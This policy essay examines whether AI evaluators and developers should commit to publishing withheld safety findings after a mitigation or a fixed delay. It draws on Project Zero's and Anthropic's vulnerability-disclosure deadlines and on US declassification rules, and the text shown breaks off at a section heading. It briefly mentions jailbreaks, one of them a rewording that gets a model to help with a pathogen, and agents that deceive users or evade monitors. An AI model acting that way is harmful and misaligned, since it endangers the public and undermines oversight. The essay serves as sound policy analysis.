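# Withholding AI safety findings for a limited time: release dates, exceptions and enforcement

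## What gets withheld from AI safety reports, and what a time limit would change

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, and some let outsiders test them too. Some of the findings appear in public reports, usually when a model launches. The reports leave things out, often for good reason. For example, a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a weapon would help others make one. But a company can give the same reason for leaving out a result that is merely embarrassing. One proposed remedy, used in software security for decades, is for whoever withholds a result to commit in advance to publishing it, either once someone has dealt with the danger or after a fixed delay.

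In an invented case, a small nonprofit has three weeks to test a model that its maker plans to launch the following month. One of the testers, a biologist playing a malicious user with modest training, asks the model why a step in growing a dangerous pathogen keeps failing. The model refuses, but after the biologist rewords the question, it diagnoses the fault correctly and suggests a remedy that would work. The testers write this up in two pages. The company's safety team agrees that the result is real but asks the nonprofit to keep the two pages out of the public report, explaining that the rewording trick still works, engineers are training a new filter, and the team would like to reuse the same questions on the next model. Nobody mentions the launch date. The published report has one sentence on the subject, to the effect that testers examined biological misuse and the company strengthened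 its safeguards in response.

All the reasons the company gave for withholding the two pages are respectable. The pages would also have been very unwelcome a month before launch, and the published sentence would be the same if that had been the only reason for withholding them.

### Evaluators, developers and findings

The nonprofit in this case is an *evaluator*, a person or organization that tests a model from inside or outside the company that built it. The company is the *developer*. Real outside evaluators include METR, a nonprofit whose mission is to "discover and publish evidence" about what advanced AI systems can do and the risks that follow, and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and has assessed several before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Several governments run testing institutes, and the large developers have in-house teams.

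A *finding* is a result of such testing that bears on the model's safety. It may concern a dangerous ability, such as giving competent help with a pathogen or a cyberattack; a way round the model's safeguards, known as a jailbreak; or harmful behaviour that nobody requested, such as an AI agent deceiving its users or evading the software that monitors it. The invented case contains both an ability and a jailbreak. A new filter might stop the rewording trick, but the knowledge of pathogens would remain in the model, and another trick could expose it. A *mitigation* is a change that removes or reduces the danger. A *live hazard* is a finding whose publication would still help someone cause serious harm.

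### Good reasons and bad ones

Evaluators and developers most often cite misuse as their reason for withholding findings. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, warns of two hazards in publishing biological test results. Information hazards arise when the content helps an attacker. Attention hazards arise when a report alerts someone that a particular model is worth trying, which can happen even if the report contains no recipe.

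Publication can also spoil a test. Developers train models on vast amounts of public text, so a published set of questions and answers is likely to end up in later models' training data and inflate their scores. A full account of a test may also expose trade secrets about how a developer trains or adapts its models. Ordinary security is another reason to withhold information. *How we protect confidential information* (2026), from the evaluator METR, describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know what an unreleased model can do, when the testing happens or even which developer built it, and they refer to it by a codename.

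There is also some evidence for the self-serving reasons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that developers like to advertise how well their models withstood outside attack, which gives them a reason not to acknowledge a successful jailbreak. They also cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. Both authors know the field from working in it, but they also have a stake in better reporting channels (Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers). In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. The company may have feared liability, but it is equally possible that nobody read the email.

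Fear of a delayed or interrupted launch may be the strongest motive for withholding findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount how an alleged jailbreak, limited to cyberattacks, led the US government to shut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Anthropic later restored the model worldwide, but any developer that watched this happen now knows that a single finding around the time of a launch can interrupt it.

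### Why the reader cannot tell

Readers can't tell whether something was left out of a report for safety or for convenience without seeing what it was, which a legitimate omission must prevent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes more broadly that public information rarely reveals "whether negative findings were softened or withheld." It adds that developers usually grant outsiders access through bespoke contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Readers therefore often don't know who had the power to remove a finding.

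Even the better-designed reporting rules have this problem, and in one respect they make it worse. Under the Frontier Model Forum's brief, evaluators should normally publish a summary of their main findings. But if a test reveals a weakness that an attacker could exploit, the evaluator should withhold the finding from the public until the developer fixes it, and may need to leave out which model was involved. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that the worse a finding is, the less the public learns about it. A developer can also invoke the clause to avoid embarrassment rather than to protect the public.

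A company can also conceal findings without deleting anything from a report. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), notes the practice of reporting results only for a model with its safeguards on, which makes the model look safer than it would be once someone finds a jailbreak. As an example of what a determined company can do with unfavourable data, it cites Merck, which obscured worrying evidence about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. The case shows that outsiders can rely on a misleading safety report for years, though it proves nothing about AI developers.

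A finding may also be withheld for more than one reason. In the invented case, the safety team may have sincerely worried about the rewording trick while their colleagues worried about the launch. A rule that depended on separating good motives from bad ones would be unworkable. A time limit is appealing largely because it applies whatever the motive.

### Redaction, delay, restricted sharing and burial

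People use "withholding" for several acts. *Redaction* means publishing a finding with part of it removed. For example, the nonprofit could have reported that the model gave working help with a pathogen but left out the wording that elicited that help. *Restricted sharing* means giving the finding only to selected people, such as a government institute or a rival developer whose model has the same flaw. *Delay* means withholding a finding until a stated date or event, called the *trigger*. *Burial* means withholding a finding without setting a trigger.

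Redaction limits how much of a finding is published, and restricted sharing limits who sees it. Neither sets how long the secrecy lasts, so either can keep a finding permanently from everyone without access. McCaslin and colleagues, for example, recommend that a developer omit hazardous details from its public report, show them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that party. This is better than saying nothing about the details, because readers learn that someone with no product to sell has seen them, but the details may still never be published.

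The contracts for bug bounties, in which developers pay outsiders to report flaws, restrict disclosure further. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's scheme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons forbids participants to disclose the flaws they find, "even resolved ones," without the company's express consent. OpenAI's equivalent puts all prompts, outputs and findings under a nondisclosure agreement. Requiring consent is a poor substitute for setting a date or event that ends the secrecy, because the company can withhold consent forever. The ban on discussing resolved flaws is also hard to justify by the risk of misuse alone, although an old jailbreak can sometimes help an attacker build a new one.

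Governments also withhold findings. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises reporting by WIRED on a US government exercise in which participants found 139 new ways to get around the safeguards of several AI systems. The organisers completed a report but never published it. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that it was withheld to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. No developer's launch was at stake, and there was no deadline for explaining why the report hadn't been published.

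### The Canadian guidance on selective disclosure

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by the Canadian AI Safety Institute and hosted by Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the fullest official advice on what evaluators should leave out. It is part of a series by an international network of ten government bodies that test AI. Another member of the network, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarised it as "a case for maximum transparency" in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

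The Canadian paper recommends that evaluators publish, at a minimum, the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. It names three kinds of material that may justify an exception, which it calls selective disclosure: datasets with dangerous content, insights from adversarial testing that would help an attacker, and test questions that would lose their value if they leaked into training data. It does not list embarrassment, liability or launch dates as reasons to withhold. Disclosure also depends on the audience. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments may get sensitive material under controls, and developers may need everything, including the vulnerabilities, to fix them.

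This advice would have led to a better report in the invented case. The evaluator would have left out the rewording trick and the biological detail and sent both to the developer, and perhaps to a government institute. The report would still have described the test and its result to the public in general terms. The company's request to drop the two pages entirely goes well beyond what the guidance supports.

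The guidance sets no time limit on withholding. It gives no release date, names no event that would end the withholding, and does not ask evaluators to review later what they held back. It says that protocols for "when and how" to share sensitive information will depend on the audience, but it does not elaborate on the "when". It describes how much of a test set to withhold as an open question, but does not discuss how long to withhold it. A jailbreak that the developer fixed two years ago therefore gets the same treatment as one that still works, and an evaluator could follow every recommendation and keep the details secret permanently.

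### The proposal in its two versions

A time limit would add the missing term. The promise comes in two versions:

1. *Release after mitigation.* The withheld finding comes out once a mitigation has removed the danger or reduced it to an acceptable level.
2. *Release after a fixed delay.* The withheld finding comes out a set time after the evaluator privately reported it to the developer, whether or not the developer has fixed anything.

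In both versions, the *disclosure window* is the time between the private report and publication. The best-known precedent for the second version is the 90-day deadline that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, sets for software makers. In either version, the promise need not cover everything at once, because a finding has several levels of detail, from the bare fact that it exists to the details needed to reproduce it.

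Under the Frontier Model Forum's brief, information about a specific vulnerability "may be shared more widely" once a patch has mitigated the risk, or after a preset time, such as twelve months. This wording permits release but doesn't require it, and "more widely" could mean only a few more trusted experts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a firmer but narrower rule. Nondisclosure agreements would let researchers describe their work at a high level after a fix or a set period, but would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs.

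A company can promise to publish withheld findings when a mitigation works or when a fixed delay ends, whichever comes first, or it can promise to publish only after both. Suppose the company's new filter works after six weeks and the fixed delay is a year. The first rule releases the two pages after six weeks and the second after a year, which is a tolerable difference. But if no filter ever works, the first rule publishes a working method after a year, while the second never publishes anything, despite the promise.

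Any such rule therefore has to prevent developers from withholding findings forever, and avoid releasing findings that are still dangerous. Requiring release only after mitigation avoids dangerous releases, provided that whoever declares the danger over is right, but a developer that never fixes the problem never has to publish. A fixed delay ensures that findings are eventually due for release, but they may still be dangerous when the date arrives.

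### Whether anyone has adopted it

A search in early December 2026 found no AI evaluator or developer that had adopted either version as a rule for its evaluation results. The contracts between them are mostly private, so such a clause could exist, but it would do little for the public if they couldn't read it. Some evaluators have gained more say over publication. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers could redact their own information but had no right to approve the report. However, the pilot set no date for releasing what they redacted.

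Developers have publication policies for flaws that they or their models discover in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets dated targets for publishing them. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* usually requires the consent of the software's maintainer before publication and does not commit the company to strict timelines. Neither policy covers what testers find in the developer's own models. Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 comes closer to doing so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can use it without a nondisclosure agreement and may publish once they have coordinated the timing with the company. Anthropic's announcement of the channel gives no deadline for that coordination.

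The closest thing to an adopted rule is in the terms of 0DIN, a Mozilla bug bounty programme that buys reports of flaws in other companies' AI products. Under these terms, last updated in October 2026, a vendor gets up to 120 days to fix a flaw in an application built around a model before 0DIN publishes it, and much less if the vendor ignores three attempts at contact. For flaws in the model itself, there is no deadline. 0DIN publishes once it decides, "in our sole discretion," that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. A jailbreak could therefore stay secret long after one developer has fixed it, if it still works on other developers' models. The terms cover flaws that 0DIN buys from freelance researchers, not the results of an evaluator working with a developer, but they show that an organisation willing to set a deadline for ordinary software did not set one for models.

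## How disclosure deadlines work in software security

0DIN's 120-day limit for ordinary software flaws follows a practice dating back to at least 2000. Someone finds a *vulnerability*, a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and reports it privately to the vendor (the company or project that makes the program). The finder sets a date for making the details public before the vendor writes a *patch*, an update that removes the flaw.

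### Slow vendors and impatient researchers

Before deadlines became common, most vendors preferred responsible disclosure, in which the researcher told only the vendor and published nothing until a patch was out. Its supporters argued that earlier publication would show attackers how to exploit a flaw while users had no defence. Some researchers instead practised full disclosure, publishing everything to everyone at once. They argued that attackers might already be using the flaw, that users who knew about it could protect themselves (by switching off a feature, for instance), and that publicity made vendors work faster.

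Responsible disclosure had no time limit, and some vendors took advantage of that. In *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010), members of Google's security team complained that vendors were citing the principle to delay fixes indefinitely, "sometimes for years," while attackers found many of the same flaws. Google's researchers had followed responsible disclosure for more than a decade. According to Project Zero (2019), many of the fixes they requested took over six months and some never came. Other researchers gave up on vendors. Dark Reading's *Google Seeks Redefinition Of 'Responsible Disclosure'* quotes a group that in 2010 named itself the Microsoft-Spurned Researcher Collective and promised to publish in full any flaws its members found in their free time.

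The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes researchers' reports to vendors, adopted a compromise on 9 October 2000. Hernan (2000) announced in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that, 45 days after the initial report, the group would publish every vulnerability it received, whether or not a patch existed. Before this policy, it had not published unfixed flaws, according to Luening (2000) in *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches*. Cory Cohen, a member of the CERT/CC team, told Luening that the new policy was a "middle-of-the-road decision". The deadline applied only to a description of the flaw, and the group would not release an *exploit*, the code that shows how to attack it.

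The 45-day rule is still in force, with exceptions. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the group may publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw or the threat is especially serious. It may publish later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. It also reserves the right not to publish a report, although the original announcement referred to "all" reports. CERT/CC says a shorter deadline wouldn't help because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet. It also says that if nobody published unfixed flaws responsibly, frustrated researchers would publish them on their own to pressure vendors into fixing them.

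### Project Zero settles on 90 days

In 2010 Google suggested 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing critical flaws in widely used software. Project Zero, which Google set up in 2014, gave vendors 90. When Google (2015) extended that deadline to its other researchers, it compared 90 days with CERT/CC's 45, Yahoo's 90 and the 120 allowed by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys reports of flaws, and considered 90 "reasonably calibrated for the current state of the industry." Google based the number on how fast it judged vendors could work, and very little on how long a flaw was likely to stay secret.

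Project Zero drew criticism for strictly enforcing its deadline. Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy* reports that Google published details of one Microsoft flaw even though Microsoft reportedly expected to have a patch two days later. In February 2015 Google softened the rule. It would no longer publish on weekends or US public holidays, and it would wait up to 14 days past the deadline if the vendor gave a patch date within that period. Grooten (2015), in *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism*, thought these changes were reasonable and did not seriously weaken the pressure on vendors to patch quickly.

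Until the end of 2019, Project Zero published after 90 days or when the vendor fixed the flaw, whichever came first. In 2020 it tried a simpler rule, "Full 90", under which it published all the details on day 90 even if the vendor had fixed the flaw on day 20. The team hoped that vendors would patch earlier to give their users more time to install the update before publication (Willis, 2020). A year later, Willis (2021) reported no significant shift in how long patches took, and vendors still worried that attackers would read the details before most users had updated. The team therefore set separate periods for patching and installing, in a rule it called "90+30".

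### One flaw under the 90+30 rule

Suppose Project Zero reports a flaw in a web browser on 1 July 2021. The browser's maker has 90 days, until 29 September, to release a patch. It releases one on 30 August, day 60. Project Zero waits another 30 days so that people can install the update, then publishes the technical details on 29 September.

The 30 days run from the patch, so publication in the browser example falls on the original deadline only by coincidence. If the browser's maker had released the patch on day 90, publication would have followed on day 120, 29 October. In an example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a patch on day 47 leads to publication on day 77.

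If there is no patch by 29 September, Project Zero publishes the details that day, and users don't get 30 days to install a patch first. The browser's maker can avoid this by asking for the grace period before the deadline and committing to a patch by 13 October, day 104. Publication then moves to 29 October. A vendor that expects to need longer than 104 days gets no grace period. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days, with three days' grace.

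When a vendor declines to fix a flaw or denies that it is a security problem, Project Zero says the team publishes its report with a "WontFix" label and its own assessment of the vendor's response. The reasoning is that if the vendor is right and the flaw is harmless, there is nothing to keep secret. This practice gives vendors a good reason to examine a report properly before dismissing it.

Project Zero argues that publishing a flaw before it is fixed makes little difference to attackers, while the threat of publication makes vendors fix flaws faster, which benefits everyone. Most of its reports describe only one of the several flaws that a real attack has to combine, so an attacker would still have a lot of work to do. Anyone skilled enough to do that work could usually have built a similar attack from other flaws. Vendors also rarely miss the deadline (by July 2025 they had missed it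 for fewer than one in twenty reports), and when they do, a patch usually follows soon after.

Part of that defence has weakened, because it relies on the effort needed to turn a report into a working attack, and Project Zero now believes that AI has made attackers much quicker at this. But the same tools also make it more likely that attackers would have found the flaw without the report.

### The rule of 13 November 2026

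Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced Project Zero's current rule, which the team calls "Full X". It publishes each vulnerability a set number of days after reporting it to the vendor, and the number falls in stages:

- 90 days from 13 November 2026
- 60 days from 2 February 2027
- 30 days from 3 January 2028

The team has dropped the extra 30 days for installing patches and the 14-day grace period. It has also dropped its special rule for variants, which are flaws closely related to one it had already reported. Under that rule, it added a variant to the existing report, which might already be public, and gave the vendor no new deadline.

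The three remaining listed exceptions all bring publication forward. Flaws that attackers are already using fall under a separate Google policy with a seven-day deadline. Project Zero may publish early if somebody else has already made the details public, and it will publish early if the vendor asks.

The team can still postpone publication, though less formally. Silvanovich writes that it has occasionally made exceptions and will continue to do so, and gives the example of Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors that stayed secret for 216 days. By Project Zero's count in July 2025, Google had extended the deadline for ten issues out of 2,103, and those ten came from only five episodes. 30-day deadlines may lead to many more requests for extensions.

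The change is severe for the browser's maker. If Project Zero reports the same flaw on 1 July 2027 and the patch again takes 60 days, the patch and the details come out together on 30 August. If Project Zero reports it on 1 July 2028 instead, the details come out on 31 July, 30 days before the patch. A vendor can still give its users time to install an update before the details are published, but only if it releases the patch before the deadline.

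### Why "is it fixed?" no longer decides the date

Under the 90+30 rule, the publication date depended on whether and when a vendor had fixed a flaw, which could be hard to decide. Some code runs on the vendor's own computers, where outsiders can't inspect it. Some vendors protect users by temporarily disabling the affected part of a program, and it is debatable whether that counts as a fix. Silvanovich reports that the team often had to write to a vendor several times about a single flaw before the two agreed, and expects such cases to become more complicated as vendors try more alternatives to patching.

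A patch can also be incomplete. *SoK*, a survey of AI's role in finding and fixing vulnerabilities (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), cites a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% failed to remove the flaw completely. A deadline that counts from the patch can therefore start before the flaw is fully fixed.

Willis noted in 2020 that some vendors found Project Zero's decisions about what counted as fixed unpredictable, especially when they were dealing with several of its researchers at once. This was one reason for the "Full 90" trial, which the 2026 rule revives. The problem has since grown worse because there are more reports. With AI's help, Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it wants a rule that both it and vendors can automate. The team will still track fixes and tell vendors when one is missing or incomplete,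 but its judgment of a fix will no longer affect the disclosure date.

Project Zero's old rule combined a fixed delay with release after mitigation, and its new rule keeps only the fixed delay. An AI evaluator that promised to publish a jailbreak "once it is fixed" would have to judge whether it was fixed, which Project Zero no longer does, and the safeguards involved would usually run on the developer's own servers.

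### What vendors objected to

Before settling the new rule, Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. According to Silvanovich, their main concern was that cutting the deadline immediately would hurt users, because attackers would be reading about unpatched flaws while vendors were still learning to work faster. The team partly agreed. It thinks secrecy protects users less than it used to but still helps in the short term, so it is taking nearly fourteen months to shorten the deadline from 90 days to 30.

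Vendors also warned that a very short deadline would distort their priorities. A vendor with a month until publication may fix the flaw Project Zero reported before a worse one that has no deadline. Project Zero knew about this problem long before the latest change. It acknowledged that some vendors already put its reports first, and hoped that if more researchers set deadlines, vendors would go back to sorting flaws by their impact. Silvanovich likewise hopes that vendors will improve until they can fix everything quickly. Neither response does much to help a vendor that has too few engineers to fix both flaws this month.

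A third worry was that vendors with no chance of meeting the deadline would stop trying. The gradual schedule is therefore meant to be "challenging but realistic", though whether it is realistic depends on the team having guessed correctly what vendors can manage by January 2028.

Silvanovich also opposes giving vendors more time for minor flaws, because a flaw's severity affects how much damage an attacker can do with it, not how likely an attacker is to find it. She adds that the team reports only substantial flaws. Hardware makers get no general exemption either, although they often can't fix a chip with an update. She advises all vendors to plan other ways of protecting users at short notice, since attackers may find a flaw first.

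### Anthropic's 30 or 45 days

Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic shortened its deadlines for vulnerabilities that its Claude models find in other people's software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for all others. The change applies to reports that Anthropic sends from 1 January 2027. If a vendor doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator.

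Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic still allows time for users to install patches. It generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, down from 45. It may also give a vendor 14 more days if the vendor asks and is making progress. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the target is seven days, with a possible seven more.

The table shows when the browser flaw would be published under each policy if it were reported on 1 July of a year when that policy was in force. It leaves out Project Zero's old grace period and special cases such as active attacks.

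| Policy | Patch on 21 July (day 20) | Patch on 30 August (day 60) | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 90+30 | 20 August | 29 September | 29 September |
| Project Zero, 90 days | 29 September | 29 September | 29 September |
| Project Zero, 60 days | 30 August | 30 August | 30 August |
| Project Zero, 30 days | 31 July | 31 July | 31 July |
| Anthropic, high or critical severity | 20 August | 31 July, or 14 August if extended | 31 July, or 14 August if extended |
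| Anthropic, lower severity | 20 August | 15 August, or 29 August if extended | 15 August, or 29 August if extended |

A vendor can work out Project Zero's disclosure date on the day the report arrives, but Anthropic's depends on later decisions, most of them Anthropic's own. Anthropic decides whether the vendor has made enough progress to deserve an extension. It can lengthen the 30-day wait if a patch is unusually hard to distribute, or shorten it if early publication would help defenders. It can also move any deadline in "extenuating circumstances". For flaws in critical infrastructure, or in the specifications the internet runs on, it will agree a timetable with the vendor. Anthropic also generally defers to the vendor's view of how severe a flaw is, and a lower rating adds 15 days.

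Anthropic aims to share "details" after 30 or 45 days or once a patch is out, whichever comes first, but to hold back "full technical details" for 30 days after a patch. It doesn't define the difference, so it may publish less than a complete account of unpatched flaws on the dates in the table. The security firm VulnCheck had already cited the sentence about sharing details in an earlier version of the policy as part of an apparent contradiction. The new deadlines don't cover findings that no human has reviewed, and Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic did not state which deadline those findings follow.

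Anthropic has already missed its own deadline. In its November announcement, it disclosed that it was still withholding some high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Its situation is harder than Project Zero's was under the old rules. Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) showed 5,087 vulnerabilities reported to 680 open-source projects by 2 November, 629 of them known to be patched. Volunteers maintain many such projects, and strictly enforcing the deadline would eventually have made thousands of unpatched flaws public. But the deadlines Anthropic missed were 90 days long, and from January the deadline for equally serious flaws will be 30 days.

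### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

Both organisations argue that *rediscovery*, in which someone else independently finds the same flaw during the window, has become more common. A deadline of several months makes sense only if the flaw is likely to stay secret for that long, which was probably true in the past. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that outsiders rediscovered about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities each year, or roughly 1.4% in 90 days. Anthropic now reports more rediscovery as models improve, because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Silvanovich makes the same argument, but neither announcement gives a rate.

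Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a blogger whose AI agents found an unpublished flaw once he knew roughly what it was about. If rumours are enough for an attacker to find a flaw, secrecy can fail before anyone leaks a technical detail. This is awkward for Project Zero, which began a trial of naming the affected product within about a week of reporting each flaw (Willis, 2025).

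The second reason is that a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because attackers can compare the old code with the new. They did this long before AI, but it took them time, which made the 30-day wait useful. Silvanovich now thinks it reasonable, if imperfect, to assume that they can do it instantly. On that assumption, withholding the details after a patch mostly keeps them from defenders and gives users "a false sense of secrecy" about a flaw that attackers already understand.

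Anthropic agrees about the trend. In *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense*, it warns companies that the time between a patch and an attack based on it is shrinking. It doesn't make this point in the announcement of its new deadlines, where the other reason it gives is that AI can now help vendors write fixes faster. Despite the warning, Anthropic has kept a 30-day wait after patches. The two policies can both be sensible if skilled attackers need only the patch while less capable ones still need the published details, but neither organisation has given figures on how many attackers fall into each group.

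Independent evidence for the speed-up is mixed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues, some of whom work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, examined a decade of public records, including more than 300,000 vulnerability entries and the timelines of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures. They found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but that neither the time from disclosure to attack nor the time from report to fix had noticeably changed.

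Records of past attacks may lag behind what the newest models can do, and Project Zero and Anthropic are setting rules for 2027 and 2028. The result on fixes is more troubling for them, because both are counting on vendors to speed up. If vendors don't, many more flaws will be published before they are patched under a 30-day deadline than under a 90-day one.

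## How governments put dates on secrets

The United States government also sets release dates for some of its secrets in advance, but it delays release for decades, while software researchers typically wait days. Officials can *classify* information if its release would damage national security, which limits it to people with a security clearance, and can later *declassify* it, which lifts that restriction. The government has required automatic declassification of old records since 1995, so there are many years of evidence about what happens when the dates arrive.

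### From classification to release

The current schedule comes from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Any president can replace such an order without Congress's approval, but this one was still in force in August 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The office, part of the National Archives, supervises the classification system.

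An official who classifies a report on 10 March 2026 must name a date or event that will end the secrecy, such as the close of a military operation. If no earlier date is possible, the limit is normally ten years (10 March 2036), but the official can choose up to 25 years (10 March 2051) if the report is sensitive enough. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks government secrecy, welcomed the order's new principle that "no information may remain classified indefinitely."

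A record also loses its classification on 31 December of the year it turns 25 (here 2051), even if nobody has reviewed it. This rule covers only records with permanent historical value, which are a small minority. Agencies can eventually destroy the rest.

An agency that wants more time must claim one of nine exemptions and show that release would "clearly and demonstrably" be expected to cause the harm described in that exemption. The exemptions include intelligence methods still in use, information that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and current weaknesses in systems that matter to national security. An exemption normally lasts until the record is 50 years old, in this case until the end of 2076.

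The order allows a longer period, 75 years, for the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. These can stay secret until the end of 2101, and the official can set that date at the start. An informant's family may be in danger long after the operation ends, and an old weapon design may still work. In extraordinary cases, agencies can ask to keep other information secret past 50 years. They can also ask to keep specific information secret past 75. So although the order bans indefinite secrecy, it sets no maximum period.

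The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel approves, rejects or amends the exemptions. Its members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor's staff. Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular classified document and, if the agency refuses twice, appeal to the panel. Only the president can overrule the panel. Under the previous rules, the intelligence agencies could veto its decisions to declassify.

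The order also forbids officials to classify information, or keep it classified, to prevent embarrassment or hide a mistake. This is more explicit than the Canadian guidance for AI evaluators, which leaves embarrassment off its list of reasons for withholding findings. But outsiders can rarely check an official's motives, so the ban would be hard to enforce without the declassification dates.

### Nuclear secrets have no date

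Congress made separate secrecy rules for nuclear weapons in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954. The act defines *Restricted Data* as information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to generate energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it.

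Restricted Data stays secret until the Department of Energy decides that publishing it would pose no undue risk to the country's defence and security. The department is supposed to keep its secrets under review, but the act sets no deadline for releasing them. A document containing Restricted Data carries no declassification date for that material, which is also exempt from the 25-year rule.

The argument for setting no release date is that the physics of a bomb does not change. A design from the 1950s would be obsolete in the American arsenal but extremely useful to a country building its first weapon, and it can't be patched the way a software flaw can. An automatic release date would make the design public even if it were still dangerous.

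The objection is that the category also covers material that could safely be published. That material stays secret unless someone persuades the department to release it, whereas under the executive order secrecy eventually ends if no one acts. The doctrine can also make it a crime to discuss information that is already public.

The act does not cover biological or chemical weapons. Their key design concepts fall under the executive order, so they have release dates, though very distant ones. Either approach could therefore serve as a precedent for an AI finding about a pathogen. Physical danger alone doesn't explain why the law treats these weapons differently from those the act covers.

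### Patent secrecy, renewed every year

A patent application has to explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, so publishing an application for a weapon could help others build it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a government agency that believes publication would harm national security can have the patent office impose a *secrecy order*. The inventor then gets no patent and can be fined or imprisoned for telling anyone about the invention.

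In peacetime, a secrecy order lasts one year and lapses unless the agency asks to renew it. In theory this is much stricter than the 25-year rule, because the agency has to decide every year that secrecy is still necessary. However, the law suspends the renewal requirement during wars and national emergencies. President Truman declared an emergency in 1950 that kept orders in force until 1979, so the requirement had almost no effect for its first three decades.

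The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the patent office's recent figures. The last column shows rescinded orders as a share of those in force at the start of the year.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | Share rescinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 0.14% |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 0% |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 0.10% |
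| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 0.45% |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0.65% |

Over the five years, the government imposed 674 orders and rescinded 81. On average, about 99.7% of existing orders remained in force each year, and in 2021 all of them did. The change in the number of orders in force exactly equals the number imposed minus the number rescinded, so there is no sign that any lapsed because an agency forgot or declined to renew them. Agencies sometimes rescind more orders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy 2018* (2018) counted 77 rescissions in the 2018 fiscal year, but that was only 1.3% of the orders in force at the start of that year.

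Renewal seems to have become routine, though these numbers don't prove it. Most of the inventions seem to have military uses, and some may well stay sensitive for decades. Outsiders can't tell how many, because the current criteria are secret. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, notes that the last readable list of sensitive subjects dates from 1971 and includes solar generators and inflatable boats. At least one order long outlived its purpose. An application filed in 1936 for a manual code machine didn't become a patent until 2000.

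The procedure makes renewal easy. Under the law, as published on the government site GovInfo, the head of the patent office "shall renew" an order when the agency gives notice, so the patent office cannot refuse. An inventor can petition to have the order lifted, but the United States Patent and Trademark Office forwards such petitions to the relevant defence agency for decision, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). It expects about five petitions a year. Inventors can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but as Nestor points out, they may not know why the government chose their invention.

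Most recipients of these orders also have little reason to object. Of the 674 new orders, 76 fell on private inventors and the rest covered inventions by government employees or contractors. In most cases, then, the government is keeping its own work secret, and nobody with a competing interest is present when the order comes up for renewal.

### Software flaws the government keeps

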